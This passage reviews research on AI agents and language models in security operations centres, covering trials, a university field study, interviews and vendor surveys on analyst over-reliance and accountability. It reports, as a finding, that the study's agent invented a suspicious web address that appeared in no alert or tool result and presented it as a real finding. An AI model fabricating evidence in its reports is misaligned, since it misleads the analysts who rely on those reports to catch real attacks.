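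The study included alerts that the underlying classifier was likely to get wrong. On harmless events that looked like attacks, no participant answered correctly when given all the information, but seven of 13 answers (53.8%) were correct when participants were given the selection. The system alone scored 33.3%. The improvement is encouraging, but the sample is small. When participants could change the selection, their score on these alerts fell back to zero. Everyone did this condition last, so tiredness may have contributed. Singh and colleagues suspect that changing the selection required more expertise than their participants had.

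None of the three conditions included a recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether evidence without a recommendation prevents over-reliance. All three also showed AI explanations, so the gain came from showing people less information. A direct test would give professional analysts the same planted errors in two forms, once with a verdict and once with only the evidence for and against it.

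## Field studies in working security operations centres

Analysts in a field study work on real alerts and are accountable for the results, unlike those in an experiment such as Bono's. But an experimenter can plant a wrong verdict and count how many analysts accept it, while field researchers have no set of correct verdicts to check against. Field studies are therefore good at measuring how much analysts rely on a system, but much worse at showing whether its output justified that reliance.

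### A read-only agent in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes about 14 months of fieldwork in a large university's SOC. Two doctoral students took jobs there as tier 1 analysts and worked regular shifts, a method called participant observation. Most of their colleagues were also students, who worked 10 to 20 hours a week and stayed for a year or two.

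The researchers noticed that analysts spent little of their shifts making judgments. To close an ordinary alert, an analyst looked up an outside address in threat-intelligence services, then searched the SIEM for the internal machine that had contacted it. The SIEM gave only a temporary network address, so the analyst used one system to match that address to a device and another to find the device's owner. Each lookup depended on the one before, and the systems didn't pass results to each other, so analysts spent much of their time copying values between browser tabs.

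The researchers built an agent to do these lookups and draft the report. It uses the ReAct loop, and for most of the study it ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small model that the team hosted on a single machine inside the SOC. Its tools can only read data, so a bad run wastes time but can't close a ticket, lock an account or block an address. Each draft ends with a verdict and a recommendation, which may be to do nothing.

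After several rounds of design and use in their own work, the researchers offered the agent to other analysts from 29 April 2026. The SOC's managers restricted it to more experienced staff, who were more likely to notice wrong information, and those analysts chose when to use it. By 31 July, six of them had run 108 tickets through it. Three of the six handled 100 of those tickets, so the results mostly reflect their use.

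### How much of each draft analysts kept

An analyst at this SOC closes a ticket by filing a report. For every ticket, Banstola and colleagues compared the agent's draft with the analyst's report in two ways.

In the first comparison, two researchers read each pair and assigned codes, such as "text used verbatim" or "recommendation overridden to no-action". They used 30 tickets to settle the definitions and coded the other 78 independently. They agreed on 99.2% of 2,340 yes-or-no decisions.

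The other comparison was a similarity score called "draft reuse", which software calculated from the words in both texts, ignoring their order. A score of about 50% means that the analyst used none of the draft's wording. Reports that analysts wrote from scratch still had a median score of 51.3%, because both texts mention the same addresses and machines. The score also hardly falls when an analyst only deletes text. Eight drafts that analysts had only trimmed had a median of 96.2%.

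Across all 108 tickets, median reuse was 96.7% and the mean was 85.5%. Analysts tended to keep nearly all of a draft or drop much of it. Reuse was at least 95% on 59 tickets, below 75% on 28 and in between on 21. According to the codes, analysts used the text verbatim on 35 tickets, in part on 63 and not at all on 10, so they kept at least some of the draft on 98 tickets (91%).

Analysts were more selective about the agent's conclusions. They filed the same verdict as the draft on 72 tickets (67%) and kept its recommendation on 74 (69%). On the other 34 tickets, they removed the agent's proposed action without replacing it. They never added an action or substituted a stronger one. Median reuse on those 34 tickets was still 94.2%, so analysts generally filed the agent's investigation and cut its last few sentences.

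The published counts are enough to work out what happened to each kind of verdict:

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst filed "benign" | Analyst filed "uncertain" | Analyst filed "malicious" | Recommended action removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

Analysts accepted all 38 benign verdicts. A benign draft proposes no action, so these tickets also inflate the 69%. On the 70 tickets that the agent called uncertain or malicious, analysts kept 36 recommendations, or about half. Some removals don't reflect disagreement, since the account or traffic was already blocked on two of the malicious tickets.

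Analysts changed the verdict on 36 tickets and made it milder on 34 of them. The agent may be too cautious, as Banstola and colleagues believe, or the analysts may be too quick to close tickets. The study can't show which explanation is right because nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets.

The same uncertainty affects the benign verdicts. Accepting all 38 was good judgment if they were all correct. But if the agent's benign verdicts are wrong one time in twenty, as in Bono's trial, there is about an 86% chance that at least one of the 38 was a missed attack. The records would look the same in either case, so high reuse could reflect warranted trust or over-reliance.

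### Local knowledge and disputed verdicts

More than half of the "uncertain" verdicts that analysts changed to "benign" came from one detection rule. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers "tunnels" that make a machine inside a network reachable from outside. The rule fires when a device contacts an address that follows the default naming pattern for these tunnels. Attackers use them to control infected machines, but students also use them for their own projects. The agent had no evidence to tell the two apart, so it returned "uncertain". The analysts knew that tunnels were ordinary on this network and closed 15 such alerts as benign.

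Banstola and colleagues attribute the agent's hesitation to a missing prior, not a failure of reasoning. The analysts had a value for b in the base-rate formula that no tool could give the agent. This is a strong reason to have a person review such cases, but a weaker reason to think that all 15 were harmless, because knowing that most tunnels are harmless doesn't show which ones are malicious. An attacker on a student network would benefit from an analyst's habit of closing these alerts.

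On 26 tickets, analysts also deleted the agent's stated doubt and filed a benign verdict. A colleague who later looks up one of those tickets, or an agent that searches old cases for guidance, would not see that the case had been uncertain.

Analysts can pass their local knowledge to the agent, but this has risks. In one conversation, an analyst told it that everything under the university's web domain was "not malicious". This rule prevents needless warnings about university services, but it could also suppress a real one if an attacker takes over one of those services.

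On seven tickets, the agent's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. The researchers consider only one of these a clear error by the agent. In that case, a Windows computer had contacted a legitimate service that shows visitors their public IP address. The detection rule fired because password-stealing malware uses such services, and the alert linked to a record of one malware sample as background. The agent wrote as if the sample were on the computer, though its draft reported no matching activity there.

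The researchers regard the other six as judgment calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked incoming traffic that matched a known attack pattern. The agent called the traffic malicious, while the analyst closed the ticket as benign because nothing had got through. Both positions are reasonable, and the SOC could avoid the dispute by recording whether the traffic was an attack separately from whether anyone needs to act. The disagreements came from mistakes, missing local knowledge and different uses of the same word, so the 67% agreement rate isn't an estimate of the agent's accuracy.

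### Screenshots and analyst-written prompts

Analysts barely used the agent at first. It presented lookup results as text, which they were unwilling to accept even though it was correct. One analyst insisted on repeating the queries in each tool, which removed any reason to use the agent.

On 28 May the researchers added screenshots to the agent's drafts. Whenever the agent looked something up, a separate program opened the corresponding page in the source system and attached a screenshot. The model could only produce text, so it couldn't have invented the image. Analysts could now confirm a lookup at a glance, which reduced the checking time V in the condition V + eT < T without making the agent more accurate.

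Analysts' use of the agent then rose sharply, from 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in its first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four weeks that Banstola and colleagues report, with a peak of 65.4% in one week. Of the reports on the 105 tickets after the change, 78 included all the agent's screenshots and 17 included some. Median reuse was 50.0% before the change and 96.7% after it, but only three tickets predate the change, so that comparison means very little. The increase in use is better evidence, although the analysts were also becoming familiar with the agent, and its weekly use depended on who was on shift.

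Banstola and colleagues conclude that verifiability was the key to adoption, but the figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the agent saved analysts work. Analysts at this SOC always put screenshots in their reports, so a draft without them left the most tedious part of the job unfinished. Once the agent supplied them, an analyst could file the draft as it stood. Attaching a screenshot doesn't prove that the analyst studied it. Both explanations are probably partly true, and measuring how much each contributed would require a record of which evidence analysts opened and for how long.

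A screenshot also verifies only part of a claim. In the case of the Windows computer, a screenshot of the malware record would have been genuine, but the error was in connecting that record to the computer. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study also missed most errors of interpretation.

Analysts could also rewrite the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that set the order of its lookups, when it should drop a line of inquiry, and the layout of its report. Reuse varied a good deal with the prompt:

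| Prompt | Tickets | Median reuse | Mean reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% | 76.1% |
| Default as revised by the researchers | 15 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% | 91.1% |

Banstola and colleagues argue that analysts grew more comfortable trusting the agent as they shaped its behaviour. The middle row suggests that much of the effect came from format. The revised default changed only the report's layout, not the agent's tools or workflow, yet its median reuse was 24 points higher than the original's. The groups aren't strictly comparable, since the revision came late in the study and analysts chose their own prompts. Still, an analyst who has specified the layout will have less to edit, whether or not she trusts the contents more.

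Personal prompts may also make the agent less useful as a second opinion. If an analyst habitually stops investigating once an address turns out to have a clean reputation, she can write that habit into the prompt. The agent will then stop at the same point and agree with her.

### Evidence that analysts checked the agent's work

The records contain some signs of independent work by analysts. On 51 tickets, nearly half the total, they added to the filed report at least one picture that the agent hadn't captured. On 12 tickets, they filled in a device, a user or the contents of network traffic after the agent's tools returned nothing. These figures suggest that analysts didn't simply paste whatever they received, but they don't show whether analysts checked the agent's claims.

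Analysts rarely questioned the agent directly. They sent it a follow-up message on only 17 tickets, most often to demand raw evidence or ask for a different format. They abandoned the draft text on 24% of those tickets, compared with 7% of the others. When they restarted the investigation in a new conversation, often with a different prompt, they abandoned the text on only one of 14 tickets. Analysts may have abandoned more drafts after follow-up messages because those tickets were harder.

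One of those messages revealed that the agent had made up a web address. While investigating a tunnel alert, it had named the address as suspicious. The address matched the pattern in the rule but appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool result. It looked like a real finding in the draft, and the analyst discovered the problem only by asking where it had come from. Two other mistakes were far easier to notice because they returned errors. The agent gave one tool the wrong kind of address and called another by a name that didn't exist.

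The discovery shows only that one analyst questioned one claim, though Banstola and colleagues take it as proof that analysts remained vigilant. They report no other fabrication in the 108 tickets, which is more reassuring, but they also built the agent and coded the transcripts themselves.

The conditions also encouraged vigilance. The analysts were experienced, the researchers had told them to treat the output as decision support, and the SOC had not officially approved the agent, so they used it at their own risk. Banstola and colleagues acknowledge that trust might change if management formally adopted such a system. Analysts who know their employer has vetted a tool may well feel less responsible for its mistakes.

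### Time saved

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the agent saved its three main users 30–50% of the time spent on a ticket. They timed each assisted ticket from when the analyst loaded it into the agent to when they closed it. They had no equivalent record for manual tickets, so they asked the analysts how long those usually took.

| Analyst | Assisted tickets | Median time with the agent | Analyst's estimate by hand |
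|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, or up to an hour for a novel case |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine case, 20–30 for a complex one |

The clock kept running when analysts took a break or turned to another alert, so the measured times overstate the work. That makes the result for A3 fairly convincing. The result for A2 depends on where in the estimated range a typical ticket falls. A5 said the agent saved ten minutes per ticket, which is impossible on a routine ticket that takes eight minutes by hand. Analysts also chose which tickets to bring to the agent, and they may have picked quicker ones than average.

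Speed may not be the best measure of the benefit. A2 reported using the spare time to examine tickets in more depth, which would improve the work without shortening it. A2, who used the Companion agent most, also said near the end, "I don't work tickets without the Companion". Such reliance raises the question of how well analysts would investigate by hand after a year.

### Chatbots and companion tools at two companies

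*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyses older field data. The study is separate from ContextBuddy, though the teams overlap. It covers 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, which monitors other organisations' systems. They used GPT-4 through a chat window with no connection to the internet or to the SOC's own tools, so it was an assistant rather than an agent.

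About 31% of the queries concerned commands, typically what a line of code found on a machine would do. Another 22% were requests for help with writing, such as making an incident description clearer, and 11% concerned scripts and search patterns. Of the 532 conversations with more than one query, 75% had only two or three.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to make sense of evidence and made the decisions themselves. CSIRO, the Australian research agency, similarly says that analysts preferred evidence and context that supported their own decision-making. The logs show what analysts asked for, but they are weaker evidence of what analysts preferred. The model had no access to the alerts, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so nobody could have given it a full case and asked for a decision.

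Explaining a command can also amount to deciding whether it is a threat. If the model wrongly explains that a command is part of a routine update, the analyst may close the alert without asking whether it is malicious. Singh and colleagues measured analysts' use of the model but not their reliance on it. They didn't grade the model's answers or follow what analysts did with them, so they can't say how often analysts were misled in this way.

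Use grew over the ten months from fewer than 10 queries a day to more than 30, and the number of analysts active in a month rose from 4 to 25. But use was very uneven, with one person sending about 600 of the queries and 34 of the 45 analysts using the tool only lightly. The university SOC had the same imbalance. Averages from volunteers therefore reflect enthusiasts more than colleagues who tried a tool briefly and gave up, and those colleagues' reasons for stopping would be useful to anyone studying trust.

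Lochner and Keplinger (2025), in *Collaborative Intelligence*, also analysed ten months of voluntary language-model use in live operations and sorted the conversations by topic. Lochner co-wrote both papers and the deployment appears to be the same, so the papers shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Microsoft's early research on its Guided Response system in live operations is now mainly of historical interest. Singh and colleagues point out that it measured the performance of the whole system, not how individual analysts used it. Totals alone can't show whether a system closes incidents faster because analysts make better decisions with it or because they check less.

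A study of a company SOC gives some support to the university study's account of adoption. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, April 2026) reports on six months that two doctoral students spent with the security team of a multinational company. The team worked entirely remotely, and the 18 participants included its managers. The study adds a second site but is only partly an independent replication, because Lende and Ou co-wrote both papers and some of the same grants funded both.

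Hahn and colleagues built three tools with the analysts: one wrote search queries, one traced the cause of an incident, and one found machines that had stopped reporting to the security software. The query tool did badly at first. It relied mostly on examples from the vendor's website, and it filled in generic or invented values because it couldn't read the alert under investigation. The researchers added a box for pasting in logs, and the SOC's director told analysts to contribute examples from their own work. Analysts then used the tool more often and found it less disruptive.

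The third tool was supposed to fetch data from internal systems by itself, but company rules required approval that the researchers never obtained, so analysts had to supply the data by hand. An agent's autonomy can depend as much on a governance committee's approval as on analysts' trust.

According to Hahn and colleagues, analysts treated the tools' output as provisional. They judged it by whether they could inspect it quickly, whether similar inputs gave stable results, and whether checking it took more time than the tools saved. This agrees well with the response to screenshots at the university. But the evidence for adoption consists of observations and favourable remarks, with no count of how often analysts used the tools or rejected the results. People also made those remarks to the researchers who had built the tools for them.

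Hahn and colleagues report that a new recruit praised the tool that traces causes, saying "I start my investigation with this", and suggested it for training others. The remark deserves more concern than they give it, because a recruit who begins every case with the tool's explanation gets little practice at forming one and may not recognise when the explanation is wrong. The university SOC had kept its agent away from inexperienced staff because they were more likely to miss its errors.

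### Closing alerts automatically and measuring the misses

None of these studies gives an error rate. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) does, but for a much simpler system. The system runs at Sophos, a company that monitors customers' networks, and is a conventional classifier that uses no language model and does no investigation of its own. It estimates the probability that an analyst would investigate each new alert, based mainly on how analysts treated similar alerts over the past day, week and month. If the probability is low enough, the system closes the alert with no person involved.

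The system studied by Turcotte and colleagues processed about 3.1 million alerts over six months and closed 61% of them. They put the false negative rate, the share of alerts worth investigating that the system closed, at 1.36%. In tests on past data, a cut-off of 50% would have missed about 22% of the alerts that analysts investigated, so the live system evidently uses a much more cautious one.

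The 1.36% comes from a continuous check in which the system sends analysts a sample of the alerts it would have closed, drawn from every category, to process. Turcotte and colleagues don't train the system on its own closures, so the sample also supplies new training data. Bono's trial suggested a similar safeguard for phishing emails that an agent has cleared.

They calculate that the system wrongly closes less than one alert per customer per week. In their historical data, analysts investigated about 13% of alerts. If the same share applied to the live system, it would have wrongly closed roughly 5,700 alerts in total over six months. Most of these probably didn't hide an attack from the company entirely, because in all but two cases the underlying events had also set off other alerts.

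The check, like CrowdStrike's accuracy figure, misses attacks that analysts would also have dismissed. A classifier of this kind at the university would soon have learned to close tunnel alerts, and analysts reviewing the sample would have agreed with it.

Sophos relies on the classifier as a matter of policy. Nobody there decides whether to trust it on a particular alert, because the alert never reaches a person. Whether the policy is sound depends on the measured error rate and the harm a missed threat would cause, and very little on analysts' attitudes.

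The same check would work for an agent's benign verdicts, but Sophos has far more alerts to sample. By the estimate above, about three in every thousand of its closed alerts were mistakes, so a sample of several thousand gives a usable estimate. The university's analysts accepted 38 benign verdicts in three months. Even if they had reinvestigated all 38 and found no errors, the agent's true error rate could still have been as high as 7 or 8%.

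## Interviews with practitioners

The university SOC's records show that analysts cut the agent's recommended action from 34 of 108 reports, but rarely show why. Interviewers can ask for reasons, and can also talk to people who never close tickets, such as the managers who decide what an agent is allowed to do.

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from SOCs at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees were seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red teamers (who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses) and six managers, including four chief information security officers (CISOs). All 25 had already used language models.

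### How the interviews worked

The sessions lasted 79 minutes on average, and each participant worked on an online whiteboard while thinking aloud:

1. They listed any uses they could imagine for language models in a SOC.
2. They placed each use on a grid according to its likely impact and its feasibility.
3. They drew an ideal workflow for one use, then argued against their own design.
4. They rated the likelihood and impact of five risks that the researchers had chosen: invented facts, bias, declining performance as threats change, over-reliance and data leaks.

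Thurner and colleagues also separated what participants had experienced from what they expected. A description of a tool that the participant's SOC ran counted as experience, while a prediction of a problem that hadn't yet occurred counted as expectation, even if it came from the same person. When it was unclear, the interviewer asked. The distinction is weaker in the summary tables, where one participant's experience is enough to mark a whole category as experience-based. The paper's peer reviewers objected that this can make a finding look better grounded in practice than it is.

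The researchers didn't watch participants work or measure how often their models were wrong, and participants may have exaggerated how carefully they check. The recruitment message asked for experience with language models, ten participants came from the researchers' own contacts, and most were from Western Europe. No substantial new themes appeared after the 19th interview, so the study probably covers the range of opinion in this group well. It can't show how common each opinion is among practitioners in general.

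The interviews also used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT as their reference point, although participants could discuss other tools. Much of what participants said about agents is therefore extrapolated from chatbots that can't query a SOC's logs.

### Writing tasks and security decisions

Participants came up with 15 uses. They rated incident reports and summaries of threat intelligence as both useful and feasible, because these are time-consuming language tasks. One engineer's SOC was testing automated report text at the time of the interview and wasn't sure the quality would satisfy customers. The engineer later told the researchers that the tool had gone into production.

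Reports still carry some risk, because a mistake in one can mislead whoever decides on containment. Banstola and colleagues cite a test by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by a language model often left out critical details or introduced factual errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with the model could save effort and read better.

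Most participants in Thurner and colleagues' study rejected handing core decisions, such as detection and incident analysis, to AI. For detection, they wanted a system that treats the same evidence the same way every time. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one red teamer said. A CISO added that the SOC's millions of daily log entries were too many to feed to a language model.

The practitioners' main objection to automated analysis was that the models lacked information about what was normal in their organisation. One manager's model kept flagging routine backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. Access to logs would solve part of this problem, but the university's agent had that access and still lacked the context that students often run Cloudflare tunnels.

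About half the participants attributed unreliable output to this lack of context, and several blamed the SOC for failing to supply the right data. If they are right, buying a better model won't help much. Thurner and colleagues caution that their participants are experts in security, not in language models, so they may have misjudged the cause.

Opinions on triage were more favourable. Participants thought a tool that compared new alerts with old ones would be feasible and valuable, though most wanted it to assist analysts instead of replacing their judgment. None of them had used such a tool, and one analyst who had tried triage with a language model found it too generic for customers' systems.

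### Disagreement over automatic response

Analysts disagreed about letting a model carry out a response. One considered automated actions too risky and doubted they were feasible. Another thought acting late was more dangerous than acting on a wrong classification. "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal," the analyst said, because an administrator could unlock it the next day.

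They may have had different actions in mind. A manager who worried about automatic containment gave the examples of blocking a legitimate partner's domain and isolating a critical server, where a mistake does far more harm than wrongly locking an account. Even for accounts, "the next day" can be too late, because a payroll clerk can't be locked out on payday, although a sales representative may cope for a day.

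The CISO of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated parts of incident response with a language model. The paper's example is triage of an impossible-travel alert, so the company had clearly automated a judgment, but the paper doesn't specify whether the system also locks accounts.

The CISOs argued that automation is essential because SOCs face billions of alerts a day, though they probably meant logged events. High volume is a good reason to automate investigation but a weaker reason to automate containment, because few alerts are real attacks and people could approve containment for most of those. The argument about delay is a better reason to automate containment.

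Managers tended to stress the value of automation, while analysts more often stressed the need for manual checks. That is plausible, since managers see the backlog and analysts have to defend individual decisions. But the study wasn't designed to compare roles, and its sample of seven analysts and six managers was too small to compare them reliably.

### Why over-reliance was the greatest worry

In almost all the interviews, participants gave over-reliance the highest risk rating, above invented facts. A false statement does little harm if an analyst catches it, but if she accepts it, an attacker may remain in the network. Most participants attributed over-reliance to people more than to the technology, and they named seven contributing factors:

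| Factor | How it leads to over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Less experienced analysts trust suggestions more readily than senior ones |
| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently |
| Normalisation | As trust grows, people gradually stop questioning the output |
| Time pressure | Accepting the output is a shortcut through a heavy workload |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted people have less capacity for critical thought |
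| Presentation | A wrong explanation can still be coherent |
| Shared decisions | People feel less accountable for a decision they share with an AI |

One manager described how skipping review becomes normal. People use a model at home and it works, so they use it at work, where it also works. One day they skip the review, then they skip it again, until the model is making decisions that nobody meant to give it. A few participants admitted that they didn't always verify output. People have little reason to invent such an admission, so it is more convincing than a claim to check everything.

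The causes in the table are practitioners' beliefs and were not measured. Bono's trial supports their general fear but doesn't show whether juniors are more vulnerable. Some participants thought only experts could reliably spot a model's mistakes, yet others had introduced language models to train new staff or answer juniors' questions. One analyst feared that a SOC would eventually be unable to work without language models.

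Earlier research on SOCs found that practitioners worried mostly about false positives, which waste their time. These participants worried more about false negatives ("We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks," one CISO said) because they expected to delegate more decisions and check fewer of them.

Most participants therefore wanted language models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to a person. Many of an agent's flags are already false because real attacks are rare. One problem the interviews don't resolve is that a more cautious agent would flag more harmless events, adding to the fatigue and time pressure that participants blame for over-reliance. Analysts who often soften a cautious agent's verdicts, as those at the university did, could also soften a correct one.

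An engineer rightly suggested that over-reliance wouldn't matter if models never made errors, but people also tend to stop checking models that are only rarely wrong.

### Whether explanations help

Many participants wanted a model to show its reasoning and sources so that they could verify its conclusions. One engineer in a critical environment wanted to check the facts and ask whether each decision made sense. An analyst complained that people used to be able to explain how they got from A to B, but now they just arrive at B.

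Others doubted that explanations would protect them. The same analyst warned that a model's citations aren't always reliable, and another engineer said that a model "can provide a persuasive argument even when it is incorrect". An explanation could therefore increase trust in a wrong answer. Bono's trial couldn't test this, because no group saw wrong verdicts without explanations.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. A model's explanation that a login came from the clerk's usual device is another claim that could be false. The login record is evidence, like the screenshots in the university agent's drafts, and an analyst can read it without trusting the model. An explanation is most useful when the analyst can learn from it which record to open and what result would prove the verdict wrong.

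### Who answers for an agent's mistake

One CISO asked who would be responsible if a language model made a mistake: the analyst, the SOC manager, the CISO or the vendor. The CISO didn't expect a customer whose files ransomware had encrypted to care about the technology, and said of such customers, "They want accountability."

Banstola and colleagues hold the analyst who closes the ticket responsible, even if the AI supplied wrong information. They therefore think an analyst is unlikely to accept its output without checking it. The wider profession is less settled on who is responsible. In a survey reported in ITPro's *Cyber professionals are flocking to AI tools*, nine out of ten participants said that AI-recommended actions had led to incorrect outcomes, and half said that their organisation held human decision-makers ultimately accountable in such cases. The nine in ten would include someone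 who had seen one bad recommendation among thousands of good ones, so it isn't an error rate.

Accountability can discourage analysts from delegating even to an accurate agent. In the earlier example, about one benign verdict in 1,900 was a missed attack, so an analyst who accepted 40 such verdicts a shift would, on average, sign off on a missed attack every 48 shifts. Her employer might gladly accept that rate because it gets most of the benefit of the time saved, but her name is on the ticket when the attack comes to light. She could at least explain her reasoning if she had investigated the alert herself, but if she had relied on the agent, she would have to explain why she hadn't checked. She therefore has good reason to repeat the agent's work or refuse to use it.

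Responsibility doesn't guarantee careful checking, though. Participants listed shared decisions as a cause of over-reliance because people feel less accountable for them. A SOC can therefore hold an analyst responsible for a decision that she no longer regards as fully her own. Her approval mainly determines who gets blamed if the SOC also gives her too little time to verify the agent's work.

One solution is to hold the people who set the agent's limits responsible for the errors they chose to tolerate. Sophos's classifier, which closes alerts under a company policy, already works roughly this way. An analyst in Thurner and colleagues' study described a similar principle for playbooks, which their SOC releases only after at least two people approve them. A SOC could apply the same rule to an agent's permission to lock accounts, leaving analysts responsible for exceptions and for cases the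 agent refers to them.

Unclear laws make this harder to arrange. Among the European participants, one analyst was convinced that no regulations applied, while an engineer thought the regulations were "showstoppers", especially for automation. American participants were much less concerned about legal limits.

### Safeguards in theory and in use

Participants recommended many more safeguards than they used:

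| Safeguard | Support among participants | Reported practice |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-augmented generation, in which software gives the model relevant documents before it answers | Nearly all suggested it | One used it, to train new staff |
| Further training of a model on security data | Participants saw it as a remedy for many kinds of error | None had done it |
| Running models on the organisation's own servers | Almost all thought that private hosting would easily reduce the risk of leaks | 19 of 25 used commercial cloud services |
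| Company rules on AI use | Most favoured organisational measures | Some had rules, but one CISO's staff sent data to private email accounts to use ChatGPT |
| Human review of output | Most insisted on it | Participants called it standing practice, but a few sometimes skipped it |

Some of these gaps have practical explanations. Participants said they lacked the data, money or expertise to train a model. Their use of cloud services also doesn't prove that they uploaded sensitive logs. Human review appears to have the smallest gap, but Thurner and colleagues depend on participants' own accounts of their diligence more here than for any other safeguard.

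Despite these gaps, many participants were very willing to adopt language models. They cited competitors' investment and the need to keep pace with attackers, and one engineer said there was "no turning back now". Adoption under such pressure is poor evidence of trust, because an organisation may deploy a tool its own staff consider unreliable.

### Other interviews and online discussions

Before agents became common, Roch, Zimmermann and colleagues interviewed 27 security experts about automation, autonomy and trust in working with AI for *Augmented Intelligence in Cybersecurity* (2024). Miuyin Yong Wong and five colleagues interviewed 28 cybersecurity professionals from 26 organisations for *The Impact of Emerging AI Practices on the Cybersecurity Workforce* (2026). According to Banstola and colleagues' summary of the results, participants made substantial use of language models but had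 concerns about reliability, verification, data leaks and organisational guidance.

Those concerns closely match Thurner and colleagues' findings, even though the sample wasn't limited to SOC staff. *Perceptions, Barriers, and Integration of LLMs Across the Cybersecurity Workforce*, by Yong Wong, Luo and Mazurek, reports semi-structured interviews about how professionals perceive and use the models, apparently from an earlier stage of the same project. The 28 interviews cover almost as many organisations, so they can't show whether colleagues in the same team disagree.

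Online discussions avoid one weakness of interviews, since nobody is answering a researcher's questions. For *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts written between December 2022 and September 2025 on three cybersecurity forums on Reddit, 863 of them from a single forum. Posters most often described language models as support for their own decisions, less often triage systems in which a person approves the result, and rarely systems with full control over a response. Many reported gains in efficiency but also complained about unreliable output, the work of verifying it, security risks and cost.

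Posters associated products built for security with more autonomous triage and response, and general-purpose models with tasks such as scripting, which analysts could control and check more easily. An April 2026 preprint of the study also separates general discussion from active use. Incident response and triage were the most discussed uses overall, but posts about active adoption focused more on lower-risk tasks that people set for themselves. Interest in automated response is therefore a poor guide to how many teams use it.

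Anonymity may make posters more candid, but it also kept the researchers from verifying anyone's job. Nath and colleagues add that Reddit users tend to follow new technology more closely than other practitioners, so the posts may make the profession seem more aware of these tools than it is. The counts are also of posts, so one enthusiast or critic can be counted several times.

Many posters expected language models to reduce repetitive entry-level work, but they overwhelmingly rejected the idea of a fully autonomous SOC. They thought oversight, governance and accountability would remain human responsibilities. Security staff have an obvious stake in that prediction, but it also fits the CISO's question about who would answer to the customer.

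## Surveys of trust and autonomy

Unlike twenty-five interviews, a survey can show how common a view is among practitioners if its respondents resemble the profession and all understand the question the same way. But most surveys about agents in the SOC come from companies that sell the agents, and several mainly report managers' views.

### The main surveys and who paid for them

Strike48, a brand of Devo Technology, sells a platform that combines security agents with the log access they need. Strike48 (2026) announced its first survey of the year in May, and Infosecurity Magazine reported on the second in November. *The Agentic SOC* (DeMattia and Gruber, 2026) presents a survey that the research firm Omdia conducted for Google, which sells the triage agent described earlier. Omdia also did the research for Rapid7's *AI Is Working in the SOC* (2026). Rapid7 sells managed detection and response,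 a service that monitors customers' systems and handles attacks for them, and it reports that 86% of respondents want such a service with AI.

Three other vendors have similar interests. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* covers a November survey by Dropzone AI, whose agent the Cloud Security Alliance tested. Darktrace, which published *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, sells AI for detecting and containing attacks. Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, summarises a survey by Prophet Security, where he directs product marketing.

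The training organisation SANS is the closest to a large non-vendor source, but the security company Backslash sponsored its AI survey. Bromiley (2026), who wrote *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, also discloses there that he works for Prophet Security. *Empirical Study on Automation, AI Trust, and Framework Readiness* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, adds a smaller sample.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | Subject (exact question in quotation marks) | Result |
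|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike48 | May 2026 | 100 security leaders | "Where are you today with AI agents in your security operations?" | 36% had agents in production |
| Strike48, reported by Infosecurity Magazine | November 2026 | 534 security and IT leaders in the US, UK and Canada | Use of agents and their autonomy | 74% had deployed agents, and 30% of those teams allowed high or full autonomy |
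| Google and Omdia (DeMattia and Gruber) | October–November 2025 | 300 SOC managers and staff in the US and Canada | "What concerns you most about the potential use of agentic AI in security operations?" | Reliability of decisions and actions came first, at 40% |
| Rapid7 and Omdia | February–March 2026 | 500 security professionals, mostly executives and managers | Concern about AI governance | Leaders were 1.6 times as likely as practitioners to be highly concerned |
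| Dropzone AI, reported by ITPro | November 2026 | SOC leaders and teams | The kind of AI they want | 23% wanted investigation by AI alone, 22% with human approval |
| Darktrace | 2026 | Security professionals in several roles | "Level of AI autonomy in your SOC today" | 14% let AI act independently |
| Prophet Security (Kohgadai) | August 2026 | 250 leaders and practitioners | What AI may do without a person | 43% allowed some automatic actions, and none allowed full autonomy |
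| SANS (Bromiley) | July 2026 | 536 practitioners, plus 57 leaders surveyed separately | Which kinds of decision they were confident in AI making "without human interaction" | 37% chose incident response |
| *Empirical Study on Automation, AI Trust, and Framework Readiness* | December 2025 | 194 US professionals | Yes-or-no questions, including willingness to delegate actions to agents | Broad support for updating response frameworks |

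A vendor of AI agents benefits from finding that adoption is high, which gives readers a reason to hurry, and that trust is low, which gives them a reason to buy a product they can trust. This incentive affects which questions the vendor asks and which answers it puts in the headline, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

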